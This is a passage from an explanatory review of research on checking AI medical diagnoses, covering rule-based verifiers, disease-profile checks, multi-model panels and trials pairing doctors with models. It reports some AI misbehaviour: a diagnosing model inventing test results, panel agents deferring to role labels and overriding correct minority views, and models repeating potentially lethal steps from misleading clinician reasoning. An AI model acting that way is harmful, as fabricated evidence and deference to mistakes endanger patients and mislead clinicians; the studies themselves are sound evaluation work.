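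A program that compiles can therefore still be clinically incomplete. Each route through the flowchart requires all its conditions to be true, so a single placeholder blocks the route. When Abioye and colleagues tested one set of programs on 25 invented patients, it sent 18 of them (72%) down the right route. The other seven results included a request for human review, which is safer than a confident wrong answer.

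The compiler also can't check whether the model read the flowchart correctly. Abioye and colleagues report 234 possible routes through the lung cancer flowchart in one table and 454 in another. A fixed algorithm counts the routes exactly for whatever version of the chart it receives, so the totals probably differ because different models extracted different versions.

Much of the difficulty comes from the guidelines themselves. Of the 544 issues the system raised across the three sets of runs, 431 concerned ambiguous wording. One box, for example, referred to a "high risk of lung cancer" without saying how high. Doctors can use their judgement here, but someone has to choose a threshold before a program can apply the rule.

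Fixed checks are simpler when a record already contains the right answer. *DIASENTINEL* (Shueh, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that estimates a patient's risk of developing type 2 diabetes within a year and writes a report for the doctor. A program checks whether the report gives the right risk score, laboratory values, trends and guideline citations. In one test, the researchers changed a report to say that a patient's fasting blood sugar was rising. The program flagged the claim because the stored trend was stable.

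The program caught all 12 errors that Shueh and colleagues planted and raised no false alarms on 12 correct examples. This is encouraging, but the test is too small to estimate the program's error rate well. A check that caught only 78% of errors would still have about a 5% chance of catching all 12. The researchers also designed the errors around what the program checks, and they say that the test doesn't establish reliability in clinical use.

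Their system also uses a language model to check whether guideline passages support the report's recommendations. The model caught 16 of 20 unsupported claims and wrongly flagged none of 20 supported ones. In three of the four misses, it answered "uncertain" and the system treated that as a pass. Treating "uncertain" as a warning would have raised the total caught to 19, but might have caused more false alarms elsewhere. The model gave identical verdicts in three repeated runs, so running it again would not have caught the remaining errors. The same model also writes the reports, so it is a less independent check than the program.

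Even if perfect, these checks would not show that the risk estimate was right, because a report that accurately repeated the estimate would pass whether or not the patient later became ill. Of the roughly 300 patients in the test data who developed diabetes within a year, about 48 were in the low-risk group. Their low estimates weren't necessarily mistakes, since only about 2% of that group developed the disease.

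Checking diagnosis codes has a similar limit. In the haemorrhage case, RE-MCDF's final list gives cerebellar dysfunction the code G31.84, which means mild cognitive impairment in the American version of ICD-10. A program that checked only whether the code existed would accept it. Checking each code against the name of its diagnosis would catch this error, but it would not catch a wrong diagnosis listed with its correct code.

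### Checking for missing evidence

Most of these checks examine what the model has written, but *VeriDx* (Cao and Chen, 2026) also checks for what the model has left out. Its profile of each disease lists the findings for and against it, the diseases that resemble it, the tests it requires and the conditions for making a final diagnosis. A model drafted the profiles from 2,563 guidelines and reference documents on lung disease, and physicians reviewed the drafts.

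When the diagnosing model proposes a disease, VeriDx marks each item in that disease's profile as satisfied, unresolved or violated. A missing test result counts as unresolved, never as negative. This rule is meant to prevent the mistake GPT-OSS-20B made in OncoRounds, when it defaulted to the ordinary form of a lymphoma without requesting the genetic test. In the Kaposi sarcoma case, a profile for HIV would presumably require a positive HIV test, so VeriDx would mark the missing test as unresolved even though the diagnosis was coherent.

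The system can add tests or alternative diagnoses and postpone a final decision, but it may remove a diagnosis only if there is explicit evidence against it. This restriction should help protect correct diagnoses from unnecessary revision, but it also makes a wrong diagnosis harder to remove when the evidence against it is still missing.

Cao and Chen tested the system with GPT-5.5 on 188 complex lung cases, giving it each case's information in three stages. The table shows average scores out of 1 on three of their six measures.

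| Version | Revising the list of diagnoses | Choosing tests | Final diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without disease profiles | 0.36 | 0.33 | 0.62 |
| Without the check before a final diagnosis | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.65 |
| Full system | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| Full system with profiles written by specialists | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.72 |

Some improvement in choosing tests was to be expected, because the system adds tests from the profiles and the specialists who wrote the reference answers probably follow similar guidelines. The rise in the final diagnosis score from 0.62 to 0.71 is better evidence that the profiles help. Profiles drafted by a model worked nearly as well as those written by specialists, which matters because writing them by hand for every disease would take a lot of work.

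A language model still has to extract the claims from the reasoning and decide whether each requirement is met. If it misreads a contradiction, the profile can't correct it. Cao and Chen acknowledge this limitation and note that they have tested the system only on lung disease.

They conclude that many diagnostic errors come from requirements that the model failed to meet earlier in its reasoning, but another of their experiments gives this only limited support. When they replaced the models' first list of diagnoses and tests with one written by specialists and let the models continue, GPT-5.5's accuracy rose from 0.30 to 0.36. If wrong first lists were the main cause of the errors, correcting them should have helped much more. Accuracy rose to 0.88 when they replaced the second list as well, but by that stage the specialists' list probably contained the answer or something close to it.

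## Panels of models that review one another

VeriDx still relies on one language model to read the case. In a panel, several agents, each a language model with its own instructions, give opinions on the same patient, and the system combines these opinions into one diagnosis. The agents can all use the same model, as in RE-MCDF, or different models.

Panels are used in the hope that one agent will catch another's mistake. Whether this happens depends partly on what information each agent receives before making its own assessment, because an agent that starts with another's diagnosis may anchor on it.

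### What each reviewer sees

In the simplest design, every agent reads the same record, but each is told to answer as a different specialist, such as a cardiologist or a radiologist. In the Kaposi sarcoma case, an agent in the role of a transplant specialist might have noted that transplant patients also take co-trimoxazole and valaciclovir. The role adds no knowledge to the model, but it may lead the model to use knowledge it otherwise wouldn't.

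A devil's advocate reads the proposed diagnosis and argues against it, which makes the panel less likely to approve a diagnosis too easily. But it is told to object whether the diagnosis is right or wrong, so its objection is little evidence of an error unless it points to a specific finding. Models also tend to overreact to criticism, as the city-latitude experiment showed, so a weak objection could overturn a correct diagnosis.

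In a debate, agents read one another's opinions and respond over several rounds, usually until they agree or reach a limit. A supervising agent often writes the final answer. If the agents speak in turn, the second reads the first one's diagnosis before giving its own.

Panels can avoid this by having each agent diagnose the patient before it sees any other answer, which makes early disagreement visible. Like voting, though, this blinding can't remove a mistake that most of the agents make.

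A system can also give its agents different information. One agent might order tests, a second interpret the results and a third make the diagnosis. A misleading summary can't influence an agent that never sees it, but that agent may also lack a finding it needs.

### An early devil's advocate

In *Mitigating Cognitive Biases in Clinical Decision-Making Through Multi-Agent Conversations*, Ke, Yang and colleagues (2024) tested a devil's advocate on 16 cases in which a cognitive bias had led doctors to a wrong diagnosis. Fifteen came from published reports and one from a doctor's own experience. The researchers gave GPT-4 Turbo only the information available before the original mistake.

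In the most successful version, GPT-4 played four roles. A junior resident made the first diagnosis, and a second resident acted as devil's advocate. A senior doctor pointed out possible biases and kept the discussion from ending too soon, and a recorder summarised it. The researchers ran each case five times.

The first diagnosis was wrong in all 80 runs. After the discussion, the right diagnosis was one of the top two in 61 runs (76%), compared with 51 runs (64%) without the senior doctor. In one case, a young woman had sharp chest pain and an X-ray reported as showing nothing acute. The first agent diagnosed a blood clot in the lung, but the discussion led to the correct diagnosis, a collapsed lung that the X-ray report had missed.

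The improvement looks larger than it is. The instructions told the first resident to make swift assumptions, so a score of zero doesn't represent GPT-4's ordinary ability. The first score also counted only one diagnosis, while the final score counted two. Because the first diagnosis was always wrong, the devil's advocate had no correct diagnoses to overturn. A fair test would include patients whose first diagnosis was right.

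Three doctors each worked through the 16 cases and could name three possible diagnoses for each, but they included the right one in only 23 of 48 attempts (48%). That makes GPT-4's result more impressive, although some of the published cases may have been in its training data.

### One model playing five doctors

Microsoft's MAI-DxO also has one model play every member of the panel. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) tested it on 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The system starts with a two- or three-sentence description of the patient and must ask questions and order tests to learn more. A separate model with access to the full case supplies the answers and makes up plausible results for tests the case doesn't mention.

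The model plays five doctors:

- Dr. Hypothesis keeps a list of the three likeliest diagnoses and updates their probabilities.
- Dr. Test-Chooser picks up to three tests that best distinguish between them.
- Dr. Challenger looks for anchoring and contradictory evidence, and proposes tests that could disprove the leading diagnosis.
- Dr. Stewardship argues against expensive tests that would add little.
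- Dr. Checklist checks that the test names are valid and the reasoning is consistent.

After conferring, the panel asks a question, orders tests or gives its diagnosis. The table compares OpenAI's o3 working alone with the same model running the panel.

| Who made the diagnosis | Correct | Average cost of visits and tests |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 19.9% | $2,963 |
| o3 alone | 78.6% | $7,850 |
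| o3 panel with a budget | 79.9% | $2,396 |
| o3 panel without a budget | 81.9% | $4,735 |
| Several o3 panels combined | 85.5% | $7,184 |

Of 304 patients, the panel without a budget correctly diagnosed about ten more than o3 alone, a difference that could be due to chance. Its savings were much clearer. It spent 40% less than o3 alone on visits and tests, and the version with a budget spent 69% less without losing accuracy. So for a strong model, the panel mainly improved the choice of tests.

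The panel raised accuracy by an average of 11 percentage points across the models tested, and weaker models gained more. The gain was statistically significant for every model except o3 and o4-mini. This fits the idea that the panel supplies a method that stronger models already partly follow.

The panel's benefit may come from its more detailed instructions rather than its roles. When o3 worked alone, it had only brief instructions to order tests, ask questions and give a diagnosis. The panel was also told to track probabilities, choose tests that separate the leading diagnoses and look for contrary evidence. Giving one agent the same steps as a checklist, without the five characters, would show whether their conversation adds anything.

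Nori and colleagues also read cases in which o3 and the panel disagreed. They report that o3 alone seemed to anchor on its first impression, while the panel often looked for evidence against its leading diagnosis. In one case, a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitiser. o3 fixated on antibiotic poisoning, ordered a brain scan and other expensive tests, and got the diagnosis wrong at a cost of $3,431. From the first round, the panel considered poisons available in the hospital. It asked the patient about hand sanitiser and confirmed the correct diagnosis for $795.

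A panel should prevent this kind of error, and one model was enough to prevent it. But the panel could correct itself by asking the patient, which self-review usually can't do. If Dr. Challenger could only have reread the existing record, the hand sanitiser might never have come up.

The 21 physicians in the preprint were generalists who saw only the 56 most recent cases and could not use search engines or other outside resources. A larger study appeared in *Science* in October 2026. *"의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개* (박, 2026), a Korean news report, gives MAI-DxO's accuracy on the journal cases as 83%. Generalist physicians scored 22% without reference materials and 36% with textbooks and internet searches. On patients from a US emergency department, MAI-DxO scored 80% and the physicians 47%.

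凤凰网's *微软推出AI医疗诊断系统* (2026), a Chinese news report, attributes much of the improvement to stronger underlying models and says the panel added to it. The best results came from OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Specialists, who would normally handle cases as hard as those from the journal, did not take part. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes that the study was a simulation and did not measure what happened to patients, though Microsoft plans a hospital study.

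### Teams from one company and from several

If models from different companies make different mistakes, a mixed team should catch more of them. *Do Mixed-Vendor Multi-Agent LLMs Improve Clinical Diagnosis?* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with OpenAI's o4-mini, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Each model diagnosed patients alone, then in a team of three copies of itself, and then in a team with the other two models.

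The three models acting as doctors in each team had identical instructions, so differences in role could not affect the comparison. They responded in a fixed order, and each read the whole conversation so far before giving a ranked list of diagnoses. A supervisor model, normally o4-mini, commented on the discussion and wrote the final list. The table gives the percentage of cases in which the right diagnosis came first or appeared anywhere on the list. RareBench contains rare-disease cases, and DiagnosisArena contains complex published cases, of which the researchers used 165.

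| Who made the diagnosis | RareBench, first | RareBench, top ten | DiagnosisArena, first | DiagnosisArena, top five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini alone | 31.8 | 53.1 | 32.1 | 46.1 |
| Gemini alone | 37.6 | 56.4 | 20.0 | 31.5 |
| Claude alone | 29.4 | 55.4 | 19.4 | 29.7 |
| Three o4-minis | 32.7 | 52.3 | 35.8 | 47.9 |
| Three Geminis | 36.6 | 51.9 | 33.9 | 44.2 |
| Three Claudes | 33.3 | 57.1 | 32.7 | 45.5 |
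| One of each | 39.3 | 61.4 | 36.4 | 49.1 |

The mixed team came first in every column. Its clearest advantage was on RareBench's top-ten lists, where it scored 4.3 points above the next-best team. Its lead was much smaller in naming the right disease first, which it did for 60 patients on DiagnosisArena, compared with 59 for the three copies of o4-mini. In the largest part of RareBench, Gemini alone did slightly better than the mixed team (36.2% against 35.7%).

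The supervisor makes the same-company results harder to interpret. The Gemini and Claude teams used o4-mini as the supervisor to write their final lists, so each team combined two companies' models. On DiagnosisArena, Gemini's accuracy rose from 20.0% alone to 33.9% in a team, and Claude's rose from 19.4% to 32.7%. Both team results are close to the 32.1% that o4-mini scored alone. The discussion may have helped, but much of the gain could have come from o4-mini answering largely as it would have alone.

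The o4-mini team doesn't have this problem, because its supervisor was the same model as its doctors. The team named the right disease first more often than o4-mini alone did, by 0.9 percentage points on RareBench and by 3.6 points, or six patients, on DiagnosisArena.

Yuan and colleagues also changed the supervisor in a test on a 40-patient part of RareBench. With Gemini supervising, the mixed team named the right disease first for 40.0% of patients and every same-company team did so for 32.5%, a difference of three patients. With Claude supervising, the mixed team scored 42.5% and the best same-company teams 27.5%, a difference of six patients. These results support mixing models, but 40 patients are too few to estimate how much it helps.

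Adding copies of a model can also make diagnosis less accurate. In another part of RareBench, with 88 cases, Gemini alone included the right disease in its top ten in 70.5% of cases, compared with 59.1% for three Geminis with an o4-mini supervisor. Yuan and colleagues suggest that identical agents reinforce one another's mistakes and abandon correct initial diagnoses, though the supervisor could have dropped some of those diagnoses.

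The mixed team also lost some correct diagnoses. Outside the 40-patient set, the comparison system listed a correct diagnosis that the mixed team did not in about 7% to 14% of cases, though the team recovered more diagnoses than it lost. Yuan and colleagues describe these losses as a "consensus trap", in which an agent that was right gradually gives in to the majority, and they recommend alerting the user when agents strongly disagree.

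The doctors in the mixed team spoke in turn, so the later ones had seen earlier opinions before giving their own. A useful follow-up would collect all three lists before any doctor sees another's, then compare a simple vote with the result of the discussion. If the vote did equally well, the benefit would come from using different models, and the debate would be unnecessary.

### Changing the findings

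An agent can also test a diagnosis by changing the patient's findings. Teachers ask medical students whether a diagnosis would still hold if an important finding were absent or different, and *Improving Clinical Diagnosis with Counterfactual Multi-Agent Reasoning* (You, Chen and colleagues, 2026) bases its panel on that question.

The system first chooses relevant specialists and makes an initial list of diagnoses. Each specialist then edits a finding in the case and measures how much the model's confidence in a diagnosis changes, which is called the Counterfactual Probability Gap. The specialists use this gap to challenge one another over several rounds, and a judge makes the final decision.

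Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model gives Kaposi sarcoma a probability of 70% with the man's full medication list and 40% without the two drugs. The diagnosis then depends heavily on the drugs, so a doctor would know which assumption to check. But the gap doesn't show that the drugs are good evidence for Kaposi sarcoma, because the same model that misread them supplies both probabilities. Adding a negative HIV test to the record might reveal more. If the probability then fell sharply, the system would have identified a test worth ordering.

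The researchers tested the panel with seven models on three collections of cases, two of them drawn from real emergency department records. The panel had the highest average accuracy with every model. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model, improved by 13.2% over ordinary step-by-step reasoning, while a small medical model called m1 improved by 2.2%. With GPT-5 mini, the panel's accuracy was 93.6% on common abdominal diseases, 66.0% on published case reports and 26.7% on emergency cases from ER-Reason.

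The panel did not score higher in every comparison. On ER-Reason, the small medical model MedGemma scored 22.5% with the panel but 26.7% when it reasoned alone after seeing a few worked examples. The researchers attribute this to ER-Reason's broad diagnoses, such as "fever, unspecified fever cause". The examples showed the model how specific its answer should be, and the panel had no comparable guide.

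With Llama, discussion corrected more wrong diagnoses than it introduced. On the abdominal cases, the published correction rate is 32.3%. This is probably a percentage of the diagnoses that changed, because the researchers also report that specialists rarely changed their diagnoses on those cases. Two physicians judged the panel's reasoning more factual and coherent than ordinary step-by-step reasoning, but both were co-authors of the paper.

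### Planting mistakes

In *Toward Vibe Medicine*, Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2026) deliberately put errors into cases to see whether a panel could stop them from spreading. They tested VIBEMed, a system in which one agent makes the diagnosis and a second plans the treatment. Both are the same model with different instructions. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 fictional cases, each with an earlier clinical error that would lead to unsafe treatment if no one noticed it.

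The researchers ran the experiment with DeepSeek-V3.2. Another model, Qwen3.6 Plus, scored the results from 1 to 5 on eight measures, including diagnosis, error detection and safety, for a maximum of 40.

| Version | Average score | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|
| Model without agents | 35.13 | 24 |
| Diagnostic agent only | 36.97 | 32 |
| Treatment agent only | 31.53 | 24 |
| Both agents | 39.20 | 35 |

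The two agents together did best and had no very low scores, which matters for safety. But the treatment agent alone did worse than the model without any role, so a specialist role can also narrow a model's attention unhelpfully.

These totals don't show how many of the planted errors each version caught, because completeness and clear reasoning also earned points. Two agents writing in sequence have more opportunity to provide both. VIBEMed's average of 39.20 is also so close to the maximum that a better system could hardly score higher on these cases.

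The planted errors were part of the case, so neither agent had made them. Tsui found that models corrected errors in a user's text much more often than the same errors in their own. VIBEMed's result is therefore better evidence of how well the system catches someone else's mistakes than of how well it corrects its own. A harder test would replace the diagnostic agent's output with a plausible wrong diagnosis and see whether the treatment agent rechecked the patient's findings.

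### Agreement without checking

The studies so far mostly judge a panel by its final answer. Zhu, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus*, also examined the discussions. They ran six published systems on 300 text questions and 300 questions about medical images. For each kind of question, they ran each system with four different models in turn, using the same model for every agent in a team, which produced 14,400 cases. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, pooling the published counts for the four models.

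| System | How it works | Text questions | Image questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model alone | Answers directly | 68.8 | 78.6 |
| ColaCare | Specialists answer separately, then review a combined answer | 69.9 | 78.7 |
| HealthcareAgent | One agent answers and others check for ethical problems, emergencies and errors | 64.9 | 75.5 |
| MAC | General doctors debate under a supervisor | 68.6 | 80.1 |
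| MDAgents | One agent takes simple questions and teams take harder ones | 68.5 | 79.6 |
| MedAgents | Chosen specialists answer, then review a combined report | 69.6 | 77.0 |
| ReConcile | Agents answer separately, read one another's answers, then vote | 68.7 | 78.6 |

On average, no system beat the single model by more than 1.5 points on either kind of question, and HealthcareAgent was clearly worse. The differences were larger on some question sets. On MedXpertQA, the hardest set of text questions, Gemini 3 Flash scored 66% alone and between 69% and 73% in the six systems. But on PubMedQA, GPT-5.2 fell from 77% alone to between 67% and 72%. Each of these figures comes from only 100 questions.

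Zhu and colleagues then had Gemini 3 Flash look for ten kinds of failure in the discussions. One was an agent repeating earlier views without adding information or rechecking the evidence. This was the norm, occurring in 86.89% of checks and at least once in 98.42% of cases. The rate per check is the better measure of how common repetition was, because each discussion contains several places where it can happen. Even if an agent repeated itself only half the time at each of six independent checks, 98.4% of discussions would contain at least one repetition.

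Repeating a correct answer is harmless in itself. But a doctor who sees three agents agree after two rounds of discussion may wrongly assume that they checked the diagnosis independently.

The auditor also found that final decisions relied on an agent's supposed authority instead of the evidence. In one case, two specialists looking at a pelvic scan kept the same answer, but the agent combining their opinions followed the one labelled "Radiology". Doctors can have good reason to follow a radiologist, but these agents were all the same model, and the label came from the instructions and did not mean that the agent knew more about scans.

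This deference appeared in 35.30% of the first attempts to combine opinions, 63.23% of the second and 68.75% of the third. Longer discussions may cause more deference, but the cases that reach a third round are also probably harder and more disputed, because systems often stop once the agents agree. To separate the two explanations, researchers could run every case for three rounds.

The final or combined answer also overrode a correct minority opinion more often in later rounds, in 17% to 19% of second- and third-round decisions compared with just under 4% of first-round decisions. In one radiology case, an agent noticed that the fluid-filled spaces in the brain had enlarged, but the system kept the majority's view that they were normal.

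Agents could also agree for incompatible reasons. Three specialist agents chose the same answer to a question about cancer staging, so a vote count would have shown complete agreement, but they applied contradictory rules about lymph nodes. The system treated the contradiction as a difference in wording.

Doctors reviewed 400 of the audited examples, and most of them disagreed with the auditor's verdict in 54 cases. In 48 of these, the auditor had reported a failure that the doctors did not see, so some of the true failure rates are probably lower. The questions were also multiple choice and came with all the evidence, so the agents had less to discuss than they would when diagnosing a real patient.

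### When good parts make a poor team

A system that splits the work among several models can also fail when the models pass information to one another. Bedi, Mlauzi and colleagues (2025) studied this in *The Optimization Paradox in Clinical AI Multi-Agent Systems*, using hospital records from 2,400 patients with appendicitis, pancreatitis, gallbladder inflammation or diverticulitis. They divided diagnosis into ordering tests, interpreting laboratory results and naming the disease.

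The researchers used half of the records to find the best model for each task. They chose GPT-4o to order tests, GPT-4.1 to interpret results and Gemini 2.0 Flash to make the diagnosis. On the other half, this combination diagnosed 67.7% of patients correctly. The best of the other combinations used Gemini 2.0 Flash for the first two tasks and GPT-4o for the diagnosis, and scored 77.4%. The best single model scored 75.6%.

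The team of supposedly best models invented test results for 165 of 1,190 patients (13.9%), compared with five patients for the top team. GPT-4o sometimes stopped before ordering essential tests, especially scans for pancreatitis. Gemini, which was not allowed to order tests, then tried to order the missing ones and made up results that became false evidence for the diagnosis.

Part of the explanation may be how the researchers chose the models. They picked GPT-4o because it covered the most recommended types of test per test ordered. That score favors systems that order few tests. Across all the systems, it had almost no correlation with diagnostic accuracy (−0.06), so it did not reflect what the diagnosing model needed.

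The comparison with the top team also exaggerates the benefit of teams in general. Bedi and colleagues tested 26 teams and eight single models, and the best of 26 tends to look good partly by luck. When they compared every team with every single model, the team was more accurate in only 52.9% of pairings.

Bedi and colleagues' teams with three different models had a median accuracy of 71.2%, compared with 74.3% for teams that used one model throughout. This seems to contradict Yuan and colleagues' results, but the teams worked differently. In Yuan and colleagues' teams, every agent read the whole case and could question the others. In Bedi and colleagues' teams, each agent did one job and handed the result on, so a difference between models could cause a misunderstanding without providing a second opinion. The difference in accuracy could also be due to chance, since only six teams had three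 different models.

### Giving one model the same computation

A panel uses far more computation than a single answer. Yuan and colleagues' teams, for instance, could take up to 13 turns, each with its own reasoning and list of diagnoses. With the same computation, a single model could diagnose the patient many times and take a vote. If that worked equally well, the panel's advantage would come from the extra attempts, not from agents checking one another.

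MAI-DxO provides limited evidence of how much extra attempts can improve accuracy. Organising o3 into a panel raised its accuracy by 3.3 points, and combining several independent panels added about as much again (3.6 points). However, the combined panels also ordered more tests, so they had more evidence as well as more computation. Pooling several runs of o3 without a panel would make a fairer comparison.

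The counterfactual panel was tested against a better control, in which a single model reasoned through each case three times and its most common answer was used. The panel still had higher average accuracy with all seven models. But its several specialists edited cases and talked over multiple rounds, which probably took more computation than three attempts, so the comparison only partly rules out extra computation as the reason for the gain.

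The closest control for the mixed team is a team of three identical models, which has the same number of doctors and the same limit on turns. Yuan and colleagues found that the Gemini and Claude teams sometimes cost more to run than the mixed team, so the mixed team's lead doesn't seem to come from extra computation. That lead was 2.7 points for the first diagnosis on RareBench and 0.6 points on DiagnosisArena, where it amounts to the single patient mentioned earlier.

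In Zhu and colleagues' experiment, extra computation improved scores very little in most systems. The single model answered only once, yet five of the six systems scored within two points of it on both kinds of question. Allowing the single model several attempts could have erased even the small gains.

A direct test would compare three ways of using one model with the same amount of computation: agents diagnose independently and vote, agents read one another's answers and debate, or agents diagnose independently and then debate. A fourth version would replace two of the agents with models from other companies. Researchers should give each version the same test results and count how many wrong diagnoses it corrects and how many right ones it changes to wrong ones.

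The result of this test would matter more for deciding how far to trust a panel's agreement than for saving computation. If most of the benefit comes from repeated attempts by one model, a unanimous panel could still be repeating that model's most persistent mistake. The possible savings are small, since Nori and colleagues put the cost of running the model at about $0.15 per case, compared with thousands of dollars in medical tests.

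## Clinicians as the independent check

A panel of models that reads only the record can't add anything to it. A clinician can examine the patient, ask about something the notes leave out, or order a new test. In the Kaposi sarcoma case, the two drugs were consistent with either HIV or earlier cancer treatment, so rereading the medication list could not show which was right, but asking the man about past treatment or testing him for HIV could have. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee, 2026) makes the general point that when two explanations predict the same observations, more observations of the same kind can't show which one is true.

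Clinicians may make different mistakes from models, so they can be useful checks even where the model diagnoses more accurately, as MAI-DxO did in its comparison with generalist physicians. But they are less useful if they read the model's answer first and adopt it. Ly and colleagues found that doctors tested for blood clots less often when a triage note mentioned heart failure, and a model's diagnosis could bias them in the same way.

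### How far doctors and models make different mistakes

Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025), in *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, compared doctors and models on 2,133 written cases from an online platform for medical professionals. Physicians had submitted 40,762 lists of possible diagnoses for these cases. The researchers gave the same cases to five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, and asked each for its five most likely diagnoses.

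The models left the correct diagnosis off their lists in 34% to 54% of cases, depending on the model. An individual physician listed it in 30% to 38% of the cases a model had missed, usually ranking it first. Physicians missed the diagnosis in 49% of cases, and the models listed it in 31% to 51% of those. When both were wrong, a physician and a model were less likely than two models to rank the same wrong disease first.

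Physicians' errors were still far from independent of the models' errors. Physicians missed 49% of diagnoses overall but 62% to 70% of those that a model had missed. Physicians and models therefore missed the same diagnosis about 1.3 to 1.4 times as often as they would have if their errors were unrelated.

Zöller and colleagues then combined the lists by scoring each diagnosis as 1 divided by its rank, multiplied by a weight for the accuracy of its source, and placing the diagnosis with the highest total first. Adding a single physician improved every model's results, although four of the five models were more accurate than the average physician. A less accurate checker can still improve a model's results if enough of the checker's mistakes differ from the model's.

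The models in this study date from 2024 or earlier. Newer ones make fewer mistakes, and their remaining mistakes may be on cases that doctors also find hard. The physicians could submit a single diagnosis while the models gave five, which probably made the physicians seem to miss more. The platform's editors may have favoured instructive cases, and the researchers say the benefit in ordinary practice would probably be smaller.

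### Who should go first

A hospital can combine a clinician's diagnosis with a model's in three ways. The clinician can diagnose first and have the model respond, or can read the model's diagnosis before deciding. In a blind arrangement, each diagnoses from the record without seeing the other's answer, and someone then reconciles the two.

*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) compared two orders of assessment, model first and doctor first, with 70 US doctors and a specially instructed version of GPT-4. The doctors had an hour to work through up to six written cases. One group saw the model's assessment before giving their own. The other group wrote their own first, pasted it into the system with the case, and could revise it after seeing the model's response. The system could also produce a table comparing the two views. Other doctors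 graded the answers without knowing who had written them.

| Who made the assessment | Average score |
|---|---|
| Doctors with ordinary resources | 75% |
| Doctors first, then the model | 82% |
| Model first, then the doctors | 85% |
| Model alone | 87% (90% in the abstract) |

The difference between the two orders could be due to chance, but the doctors who saw the model's answer first scored 8.9% higher on the final diagnosis and next steps alone, which was statistically significant.

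This doesn't show that putting the model first makes doctors better at checking it. The model alone scored at least as high as either group, so a doctor could have improved just by copying it. A doctor who always copied the model would match its accuracy without catching any of its mistakes. To measure how well doctors catch those mistakes, researchers would have to look separately at the cases the model got wrong.

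The 75% baseline comes from the first answers of the doctors who later consulted the model, so part of their improvement may have come from reconsidering the case. Their scores for the diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12.

The doctors' answers also influenced the model. Its instructions told it to analyse each case before considering the doctor's answer, but that answer was already in its context. Everett and colleagues examined 58 cases after the trial. All three of the doctor's diagnoses appeared on the model's list in 3% of cases (1 of 29) when it had not been given the doctor's answer, and in 48% (14 of 29) when it had. These cases came from only two patient descriptions, but the difference is very large. Having the doctor answer first was meant to give two independent opinions, but often didn't. Running the model on the record in a separate session, before anyone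 enters the doctor's answer, would fix this more reliably than an instruction.

A model's agreement with a doctor is harmless if the doctor is right. Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, tested 21 versions of eight models on 61 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. They showed each model either expert reasoning that included the correct diagnosis or misleading reasoning that left it out.

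Expert reasoning made the models include the correct diagnosis 20.4 percentage points more often on average, though some of this gain came from copying. Misleading reasoning lowered the rate by 5.4 points on average. GPT-4o lost 29.8 points, while Gemini 3 Pro lost almost nothing. GPT-5 lost 10.4 points with reasoning off and between 1.7 and 4.4 points at its higher reasoning settings. Some current models can therefore resist a doctor's mistake much better than the model in the trial could.

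The misleading reasoning also included next steps that expert raters thought could cause death. GPT-4o repeated 77.8% of these, and GPT-5, at its highest reasoning setting, repeated 25.9%. Both percentages match whole numbers out of 27, so they probably count any suggestion that a model repeated at least once in 20 runs. If so, a single run would repeat fewer. In the three models tested, telling the model that the clinician was uncertain recovered the accuracy lost to misleading reasoning and kept the benefit of expert reasoning.

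A model's errors can mislead doctors in the same way. Amoei and colleagues cite a 2026 randomised trial by Qazi and colleagues in which physicians, all with 20 hours of training in using AI, lost 14 to 18 percentage points of accuracy when a language model gave them wrong recommendations. This result is more useful for judging doctors as a check than the average scores in Everett and colleagues' trial, because it shows what happens when the model is wrong.

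Doctors sometimes trust AI advice too little. *Third annual transplant AI symposium* describes a study by Pranav Rajpurkar's team in which 227 radiologists interpreted chest X-rays. The AI model was more accurate than most of them, but its help did not improve their average accuracy because they gave its advice too little weight. Having doctors record their own diagnosis first would protect their independent judgement, but they could still ignore a correct objection afterwards.

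The blind arrangement best preserves independence, but none of these trials compared a properly blinded version with the other two. Its value would also depend on how the hospital resolves disagreements. Amoei and colleagues recommend sending them to a second clinician, since always deferring to the first clinician or to the model would waste the other diagnosis. The most useful next step may be a test that distinguishes between the two diagnoses.

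### Measuring shared mistakes in a hospital

Doctors and models can both anchor and still catch each other's mistakes, as long as they don't make the same ones. Suppose a doctor and a model each anchor on the wrong diagnosis in 10 of the same 100 patients. If the errors fall on 20 different patients, each one will produce a disagreement, but if both give the same wrong diagnoses to the same 10 patients, comparing their answers will reveal nothing. Both would be described as anchoring in either case, so a hospital has to compare their errors patient by patient.

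Even if clinicians and the model make errors for different reasons, they may still make them on the same patients. Amoei and colleagues describe a 1986 experiment by Knight and Leveson on 27 separately written versions of a computer program. Across a million tests, the versions failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. This can happen when some inputs are harder for every program. Some patients are likewise harder for everyone to diagnose. In breast screening, for example, cancers that radiologists find difficult also tend to be difficult for AI.

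Amoei and colleagues propose an audit that a hospital can run before it adopts a model. Clinicians record their diagnosis and plan for each patient without seeing the model's answer. A fixed version of the model then works from the same information, and evaluators score both against a reference diagnosis. The table shows the results in their hypothetical example of 1,000 cases.

| | Clinician right | Clinician wrong |
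|---|---|---|
| Model right | 84.5% | 8.0% |
| Model wrong | 6.0% | 1.5% |

The clinician is wrong in 9.5% of cases and the model in 7.5%. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong in 0.095 × 0.075 = 0.71% of cases. In fact, both are wrong in 1.5% of cases, 2.1 times the independent rate. Amoei and colleagues suggest setting a limit on this rate in advance, such as 1.2 times the independent rate, and not adopting a model that exceeds it.

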